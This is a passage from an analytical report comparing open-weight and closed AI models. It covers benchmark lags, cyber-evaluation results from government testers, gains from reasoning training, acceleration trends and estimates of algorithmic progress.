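Measuring a lag backward from the follower can also make it seem short, because the follower has usually not matched the closed model it is compared with. DeepSeek's R1 scores 139.9. The first closed model to score at least that high was o1, which OpenAI had opened to developers five weeks earlier, so R1 counts as five weeks behind. But o1 scores 142.8, and no open-weight model in the table reached that score for seven months.

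One way to estimate how long a new capability will remain exclusive is to start from the frontier model and count forward, as the next table does with Epoch AI's May 2026 scores. It includes every closed model since GPT-4 that raised the record by at least one point and had been out for six months by the end of the data.

| Closed model | Release | ECI | First open-weight model to match it | Lag in months |
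|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.0 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 127.8 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.9 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | Phi-4, December 2024 | 5.7 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.7 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.8 | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 7.2 |
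| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 145.1 | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 4.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.3 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.5 | None by 28 May 2026 | More than 6.3 |

GPT-4 stayed ahead of open-weight models for more than sixteen months. For later models the lag has ranged from two to nine months, and the two longest lags are among the most recent. Some of these figures depend on small score differences. Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-4o by 0.1 points, and the lag for o1 would have been five months if an updated R1 had scored 0.6 points more in May 2025. Some strong open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, have no ECI score, so some of the real lags may be shorter.

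### Five lags for one model

Several groups tested GLM-5.2, which makes it a good case for comparing methods. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers mathematics, software, science and cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber capabilities. AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program, and a few simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end.

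| Test of GLM-5.2, released 16 June 2026 | Closed model at the same level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 |
| All cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 |
| All benchmarks (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 |

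GLM-5.2 is between three and seven months behind, depending on the test. The two AISI results suggest that long tasks reveal a weakness that short ones do not. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 kept up with the best models of February at all four levels of difficulty. The simulated attack that AISI describes in most detail has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

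AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulations. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

Epoch AI's figures show a longer lag on narrow measures than on a broad one, as people often expect. The lag on its broad index was four months in May 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a version of the index for cyber capabilities. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning, in which models study photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture. But for GLM-5.2, CAISI found a shorter lag in cyber than overall.

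A broad score averages subjects in which the follower is close behind with others in which it is far behind, so the result depends on the mix. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on one of CAISI's school mathematics tests, against 98.7% for GPT-5.5. Both scores are so near the maximum that even a large gap in ability would not show. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Adding more long programming tasks to the suite would separate the two models much more than adding more school mathematics.

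Analysts also choose narrow subjects for particular reasons, such as a danger they worry about or a known weakness of current models, so the subjects with published lags are not a random sample of what AI systems can do.

The reception of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how widely two honest assessments can differ. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and other user interfaces on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Kimi K3 also finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking. Until Kimi K3, US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

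A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. In the 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. The two agencies also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never used one to take full control of the program, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

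The two results are compatible, because Arena voters judge whether an answer looks good, and a model can produce attractive web pages without being able to take over a network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the pattern fits US accusations that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models.

### Test preparation

Developers can make a model look closer to the frontier than it is by training for well-known benchmarks or by choosing to report the ones it does well on. For example, on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its own set of benchmarks in advance, found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

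V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests. It trailed by 44% to 60% on PortBench, which CAISI has not published, and by 46% to 63% on a partly private test of abstract reasoning. If DeepSeek had prepared for public tests, we would expect this pattern. But V4 Pro also trailed by an estimated 32% to 46% on a public set of hacking challenges. So the difference between two months and eight is probably due to both preparation and real weaknesses that DeepSeek's selection of tests left out.

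Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its own estimates of the lag may be too short.

Outside testers can also make an open-weight model look weaker than it is. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower in mathematics until CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. These effects seem much smaller than the six-month difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's.

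### Dates and missing models

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. Kimi K2.5 matched it 9.4 months after the release, which is how long o3's users had a capability that no downloadable model offered. The gap from the announcement is 13 months, which is closer to OpenAI's technical lead but assumes that the announced and released versions of o3 were equally capable.

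The follower's date can be ambiguous too. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. That eleven-day gap is small compared with a lag of several months, but it would matter if the lag shrank to a few weeks.

Unreleased models are a more serious problem, since Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results. Government testers sometimes get access to a model before the public does. CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, on flaws in Chrome. It earned 57% of the available credit, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was therefore 36 percentage points behind Mythos Preview, almost twice its 20-point gap to GPT-5.5, the strongest of the tested models on sale.

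### Closing, steady or widening

In 2024, before the ECI existed, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were roughly a year behind. By October 2025, it had used the ECI to estimate an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% interval: 1.1 to 5.3), which it summarises as around three months. Much of this drop must come from the change of method, because the later average includes the period the first estimate covered.

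The newest estimates are from the autumn of 2026. In September, Tom's Hardware summarized the conclusion of a Mozilla report in the headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

| Published | Source | What was compared | Lag in months |
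|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models on the ECI, 2023 to 2025 | 3 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models on the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models | 6 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Two open-weight models in cyber | 4 to 7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models on furniture assembly | 7 |
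| September 2026 | Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight and US models | 4 |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models in cyber | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 |

Nearly every row uses a different measure, so the last column is a poor guide to the trend. Comparisons by the same organisation are more informative. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months in 2026, which is a clear improvement. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but the two models came out less than two months apart, which is too short a period to establish a trend.

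Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four, but this is weak evidence of a widening gap. The October study averaged the lag across performance levels, while the May study averaged it across days. Four months is also well within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate. The point scores in the two studies are not comparable either, because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole scale as results come in. For example, GPT-5 led o3 by almost 6 points in the October table but by less than 3 in the May table.

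The forward-looking lags calculated above avoid these problems because they all come from one edition of the index. They were shorter for models from mid-2024 than for most models from 2025, and o3 and GPT-5 stayed ahead for more than eight months. The gap therefore probably widened in 2025. The government tests and Raschka's figure suggest that it narrowed again in 2026.

The gap between open and closed models has also closed before. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for several weeks in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini and the gap reopened. The record since 2024 is better described as a lag of three to nine months that rises and falls with each major release than as a steady trend.

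### China and the United States

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones. The results are similar because the best open-weight models are now Chinese. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B still led the open-weight models, and Microsoft's Phi-4 led briefly that December. Every open-weight record set since the end of 2024 in Epoch AI's May table belongs to DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

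American open-weight models have trailed the Chinese ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 in August 2025, eleven days after Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reached 145.8. Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro are 84 days apart in Raschka's figures for December 2026.

The lag between open-weight and closed models could soon differ from the lag between Chinese and American models. Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3.7-Max. If all the leading Chinese companies did the same, open-weight models would fall further behind closed ones even if Chinese developers were catching up with American ones.

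### Cheap models and home computers

A capability can appear in a cheaper model before it appears in an open-weight one. No open-weight model matched GPT-5's score of 150.0 for 8.4 months, but Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, reached 150.9 after just over four. Frontier companies can shrink their own models without having to work out how a rival built its models.

Open-weight models can be even cheaper. AISI estimates that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's comparison with a small closed model, GPT-5.4 mini, was more mixed. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

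A model that anyone can download may still be too large to run on a home computer. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K2's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, while the best graphics cards for home computers have about 32 gigabytes of memory. A company can rent suitable machines by the hour, but a hobbyist has to wait for a smaller model.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the benchmark scores of the best models within a year. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and fits easily on such a card, passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) less than six months after Sonnet's release. Small models may owe more of their scores to tuning for benchmark-style questions, so the wait for a small model that is equally useful in practice is probably longer.

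### A steady lag can hide a growing gap

Followers can fall further behind in ability even if their lag in months stays the same, because the gap in ability is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed of the frontier. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the record on the ECI rose by 9.4 points in eight and a half months, or about 1.1 points a month. At that speed, a five-month lag is a gap of about 5.5 points. If the frontier moved twice as fast, the same lag would be a gap of about 11 points, and followers would have to double their own speed to keep the lag from growing.

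On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time.

The ECI record has kept rising. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166 in October, and that two other models scored higher. If the scale has not shifted, the record rose by at least 6.6 points in the six months after GPT-5.5 Pro, so the frontier moved at least as fast as before.

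A backward-looking lag does not reflect a sudden jump at the frontier. AISI saw some of the largest increases in cyber capability it has measured when it tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Two months later, GLM-5.2 still counted as four to seven months behind, because that figure depends only on when closed models had passed GLM-5.2's level. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jump. If they take a year to match it, the lag will keep growing until then.

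## Benchmark records: how large the gains after an insight are and how fast they come

The time followers take to match a jump at the frontier depends partly on the jump's size. A lag in months doesn't measure that size, and raw benchmark scores measure it poorly, because five points near the top of one test can be harder to gain than twenty in the middle of another. Researchers therefore often express gains in terms of training compute.

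### Compute-equivalent gain

A technique's compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute would be needed to get the same improvement without it. To estimate this from benchmark scores, analysts fit an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute for a family of models that lack the technique. They find the compute at which the curve reaches the improved model's score, then divide it by the compute used to train the unimproved model.

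Suppose a model answers half of a test's questions correctly, which is odds of 1 to 1, and every tenfold increase in training compute multiplies those odds by four for models in its family. A new training method raises the score to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Reaching that score without the method would have taken ten times the compute, so the gain is 10.

The result depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If ten times the compute only doubled the odds, the same rise from 50% to 80% would count as a 100-fold gain. Small errors in the score also matter more near 100%. On the first curve, a score of 94% means a gain of almost 100-fold, while 97% means a gain of about 320-fold.

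Very large gains are partly hypothetical. Epoch AI points out that there isn't enough text to pre-train a model many orders of magnitude larger than today's biggest, so nobody could carry out the training run that such a gain is supposed to match.

### What reasoning training added

Reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, is the best recent case for applying this method, because it came with little extra training compute. Epoch AI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pre-training compute to match o1, judging by how scores rose with pre-training compute across OpenAI's GPT series. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models in its study most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from.

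The estimate for Anthropic's models was similar. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Epoch AI considers plausible but can't confirm, the gain was a factor of between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended written reasoning before its answer, so Epoch AI could also separate the effect of the training from that of thinking for longer. The two contributed about equally, which means a factor of roughly 3.2 each for a total gain of 10.

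Part of the gain therefore shifts compute from training to use. A developer who adopts the method needs much less compute for training but more for every answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text per question as its predecessor, and extended reasoning multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

These estimates are rough because there are few models, some test questions may have leaked into training data, and the pairs are partly guesswork. OpenAI's o3, for example, may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The curve, however, makes the gain from reasoning look too small. Newer GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, so the curve makes compute look more powerful than it was.

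Epoch AI suggested that the gain was plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues make that look doubtful, since they extrapolated a gain of about 77 for the Transformer at 2017 budgets. But they measured how well models predict text, not answer science questions, so the two gains may not be comparable.

#### Where it helped and where it didn't

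The gain varied a lot between tests. With its largest reasoning budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on practice problems for the AIME mathematics contest as on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models on each benchmark. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks, and scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the others.

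Reasoning models did little better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. One likely reason is that a program can check a mathematical answer but not a short story, so good stories are harder to reward in training. But reasoning models did do better on a test of open-ended, creative answers and on at least one test that requires understanding images.

Benchmark scores probably overstate how widely the method helps, because benchmark designers prefer questions whose answers are easy to mark, and this kind of training works best on those questions.

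*Pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, offers a separate check. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that it depends only on the first stage of training, not on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Nearly all the difference must have come from later training and longer reasoning.

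### The wave after o1

The gains from reasoning continued after the first reasoning models. In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the reasoning models that set records on the ECI and to the record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others.

On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the old line, or about nine months of progress at the old speed. By June 2026, the reasoning line had reached 162, while the old line would have reached about 144 if it had continued. A quarter of that 18-point gap existed at release, and the rest built up over the next 21 months.

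Reasoning training can't be credited with the whole difference. For simplicity, Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the steeper line also reflects everything else that developers improved after February 2025. Nobody knows whether the old trend would have continued.

The newer trend has been very close to a straight line. Extending it to October 2026 gives about 167 points, and two of the leading models scored 166 that month. On this scale, progress sped up once and has continued at the faster rate since.

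### Tests for acceleration

In an earlier analysis of models up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. It dated the change, a 90% acceleration, to April 2024.

Reasoning models may have caused the acceleration even though the fitted line bends in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. If progress jumps and also becomes steeper, a fit made of two connected lines cannot reproduce the jump, so it has to bend early. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the steeper line meets the older one around February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model.

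Epoch AI found a smaller change in METR's *time horizon*, whose growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines the time horizon as how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts.

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, and a 40% acceleration would cut that to five. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about a later update of the data, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models. At that rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate. Both analyses show acceleration, but its size depends on which models and dates the analyst includes.

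#### Eight curves and four measures

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) applied a stricter test by fitting eight curves to four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark.

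Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well it predicted later scores, mainly those from the next six months. Epoch AI then added the next model to the data and repeated the test. This is fairer than choosing the curve that best fits all the data, because a flexible curve can fit random variation in old scores and predict new ones badly.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines predicted these three best, with the line for reasoning models starting higher and rising two to three times as fast as the other. Several steadily accelerating curves also predicted them well, so it is unclear from the data whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

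More frequent releases can make progress look faster even if the underlying pace is constant. Epoch AI therefore also drew straight lines between successive records, compared the curves day by day, and reached the same overall conclusion.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, where a single straight line gave the best predictions. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before the first reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real acceleration.

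The three positive results are also less independent than they look, because all three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies have worked hardest and a computer can check the answers. A faster rise on all three is good evidence that models improved faster at such tasks, but much weaker evidence that they did so at tasks whose answers are hard to check.

### How much belongs to one insight

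Within a few months in 2024, models began to write out long chains of reasoning and use more compute for each answer, and developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning. More compute also went into training. Epoch AI's trend curves can't separate the effects of these changes.

The growth of reinforcement learning could give progress a temporary boost. Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning starts with 1% of it. If that share rises to 50% in two years, reinforcement learning compute grows about 28-fold a year. After that, it can't grow much faster than the total, so its growth must fall back toward fourfold a year. Some of the acceleration since 2024 may come from this temporary boost, although the ECI trend had not slowed by October 2026.

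Ivanov tried to separate the contribution of pretraining from that of everything after it in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity (another way to express pretraining loss), ECI scores rose 52% as fast as those at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better text prediction.

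This fits Epoch AI's two lines well. If pretraining had continued to add 6 points a year, the other 8 points would be 57% of the 14-point total. The match could be a coincidence, because Epoch AI's lines follow the best models of any kind, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result for open-weight models applies to closed ones.

#### The same bend, a year apart

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI alone. OpenAI sped up so much that its models became the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025.

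Some people attribute Anthropic's later acceleration to coding agents that help researchers build new models. nostalgebraist suggests that it may instead have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which had benefited another company earlier. If coding agents had produced an additional acceleration, the frontier as a whole should have sped up twice, but it did not.

Epoch AI's September 2026 scores are consistent with the timing. Anthropic's best score rose by about 9 points a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by about 16 points a year until Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, or 22 points a year if the period ends with Claude Fable 5, which came out twelve days later.

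If nostalgebraist is right, the lag for reasoning training depends on what counts as adopting it. Anthropic released its first reasoning model five months after o1-preview but took about a year to reach a similarly fast rate of improvement. Replicating an insight would then take much less time than learning to exploit it. The coding-agent explanation is still possible, and two companies are too few to tell which explanation is right.

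### A bend in pretraining

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining losses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that advances in AI depend mainly on training better predictors of text, and that most other methods only make use of the intelligence this produces.

Two days later, Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) analysed the figures for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. In natural logarithms, this means perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

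Steady growth in compute would normally have the opposite effect. If each year's extra compute removes a tenth of the loss that better training can still remove, each year's improvement is a tenth smaller than the last. Something else must have changed, such as the methods, the data or how fast OpenAI scaled up.

It can't have been the direct effect of reasoning training, which comes after the stage these figures measure. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. On this account, a new base model in about March 2026, known as Spud, combined two years of research, and OpenAI could then use computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. Many modest insights therefore reached the published record at once, because a single obstacle had held them back.

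gw presents this as the explanation to beat and doesn't claim that it is certainly true. It is hard to test, because 13 models spread over four years leave few points after February 2026, and all of them come from one company. A similar bend at several companies would be harder to explain by one company's delay.

The ECI had no comparable bend in 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's trend line, and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it in June. So a much faster fall in pretraining loss has not yet visibly sped up gains on the broadest measure of capability. Later training may need time to make use of better base models, or the improvement in loss may matter less than it seems.

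### How fast the compute requirement falls

A compute-equivalent gain describes one technique, while *algorithmic progress* is the combined effect of all techniques, expressed as the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given level of performance. The name is slightly misleading because the usual estimates include the effect of better data.

The standard baseline is a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell threefold a year, halving about every eight months. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, or a halving time of 20 months to two months.

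Epoch AI has collected this estimate and several later ones, including estimates from a 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, a second study by Ho and colleagues, and a December 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher. The last column of the table is calculated from the central estimates.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 8 months |
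| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 5 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10-fold | 2 to 400 | 4 months |
| Scher, 2025, median | 16-fold | – | 3 months |
| Scher, 2025, overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI newsletter, author's guess including later training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 4 months |

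All of these suggest that the requirement falls several-fold a year, but the ranges are so wide that the differences between the central estimates mean little. None of the studies properly accounts for later stages of training, because companies publish little about the compute they use there.

#### Catching up and moving ahead

Some of the differences arise because the studies measure different things. *Catch-up progress* is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a level of performance that someone has already reached. *Frontier progress* is how much the best performance achievable with a given amount of compute rises because of better methods.

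Followers can improve faster than the leader because they can train on a stronger model's outputs and they know that the goal is achievable. Fast catch-up therefore doesn't mean that leading companies are improving their methods equally fast.

Catch-up progress determines how much compute a follower needs to reach the leader's level after a given lag. If that requirement falls 16-fold a year, a company with a quarter of the leader's compute needs six months to reach the same level, and one with a tenth needs ten months. If it falls threefold a year, they need 15 and 25 months. The faster rate more easily explains the lags of three to nine months on the ECI, unless the followers use almost as much compute as the leaders.

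#### A line for each level of capability

Scher estimated catch-up progress from models released between 2023 and 2025, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For each of several scores, such as 20, 25 and 30, Scher found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier one. Scher then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute over time to find how much the compute needed to reach that score fell each year.

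The median across the scores was 16-fold a year. The often-quoted figure of 60 comes from a weighted average of 57-fold, in which Scher gave more weight to scores with better data.

Some of the lines are implausible. The compute needed seemed to fall almost 30,000-fold a year for a score of 45, but only about twofold for a score of 50. Each line has two to eight models on it, so one unusual model can change the slope a lot. In an even more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extending that pace over a year gives a factor of 5¹², or 244 million.

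A comparison of two Alibaba models looks more reasonable. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, and it costs more to run despite being smaller.

#### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, first objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for most of the result. Many people think these models used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make them easy to match with less compute. Catching up with them would then be weak evidence about catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

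Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16-fold, but the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. Shah agreed that the models had not been the main cause, but still thought this was a large change for removing two of them.

Shah's broader objection was that the method is unreliable. The results ranged from 1.2-fold to more than 10¹⁶-fold a year, depending on the score and on which compute estimates Scher included. Scher answered that this was a reason to distrust any exact figure, and had already given a wide range, 2-fold to 200-fold, as an overall judgement. Most of the results were still well above threefold.

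Scher and Shah also disagreed about reasoning models, which need less training compute for a given score partly because they use more compute for each answer. Scher thinks running costs are fairly unimportant for judging dangerous capabilities, since a single harmful task would cost little. Shah thinks they matter for tasks that are economically useful today. Newer models may also score better because developers tuned them to benchmarks or because test questions leaked into their training data. Scher accepted both as limitations.

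Scher and Shah ended up with similar forecasts. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a September 2025 model, would fall 20-fold within a year. Shah predicted a fall of about 13-fold, but warned that this measure overstates catch-up progress as Shah defines it. Their agreement that threefold a year is too low for catch-up is probably the most useful result of the exchange.

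### Selection bias

All the estimates in the table come from models that companies chose to build, and companies with large budgets may have better or worse methods than those with small ones. Parker Whitfill has argued that this can distort the results badly.

Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points on some scale, and better methods add 5 points a year. A year of better methods then adds as much as a 3.2-fold increase in compute. An analyst compares two companies in the same year, one with ten times the other's compute. If their methods are equally good, the company with more compute scores 10 points higher, and the analyst measures the effect of compute correctly.

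If the bigger company's methods are also twice as efficient, it scores 13 points higher. The analyst attributes all 13 points to compute, so the yearly gain of 5 points seems to be worth only a 2.4-fold increase in compute, which is too low. If the bigger company's methods are half as efficient, it scores only 7 points higher, and the same 5 points seem to be worth a 5.2-fold increase, which is too high.

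Both cases are realistic. Leading companies have large budgets and guard valuable methods, while companies with little compute have a strong reason to use it efficiently. Whitfill's tentative calculation suggests that Ho and colleagues may have overestimated the growth rate by as much as nine times. If they did, the compute requirement would halve in almost six years instead of eight months. The evidence for a correction that large is weak, but someone who worked on the original study writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that the criticism is potentially devastating.

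### Better data and the missing factor

Experiments avoid this bias because researchers decide how much compute each model gets. They also tend to produce lower figures. In Patel and Han's experiment, the gains from data and recipes multiply to about 44-fold between 2019 and 2025, or 1.9-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply 2.23-fold a year at about 10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

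Both experiments used tiny models, and neither tested reasoning training or other late stages, which must explain part of the gap between these figures and a threefold or tenfold fall. Even so, a rate of tenfold a year would be hard to explain by new algorithms alone. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times as efficient. The two architectures do not seem different enough to account for that.

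Better data could account for much of the missing factor. GPT-2 learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Patel and Han's version of that collection has only about 9 billion tokens. Collections from 2025 draw on the whole public web, and some use a trained classifier to select the pages most likely to improve a model. Many companies also have models write training text for particular skills.

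Distillation can make the efficiency gain look even larger. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's training, and not BERT's, gives a 33-fold gain. Followers with access to the stronger model do save this compute, so the gain belongs in catch-up progress, but it does not help the company that builds the first model at a new level of capability.

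A gain that depends on data may also be harder to sustain. Patel and Han point out that developers can filter a fixed supply of text only so many times. They did not test whether model-written text can extend that supply without making the models trained on it worse. If it can't, the largest source of pretraining gains in their experiment will run out, though they say they have no particular reason to expect this.

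## Why followers catch up and what holds them back

Whether the lags measured so far will last depends on what causes them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examines how a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could stay close to them. Many companies are in that position. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), combined.

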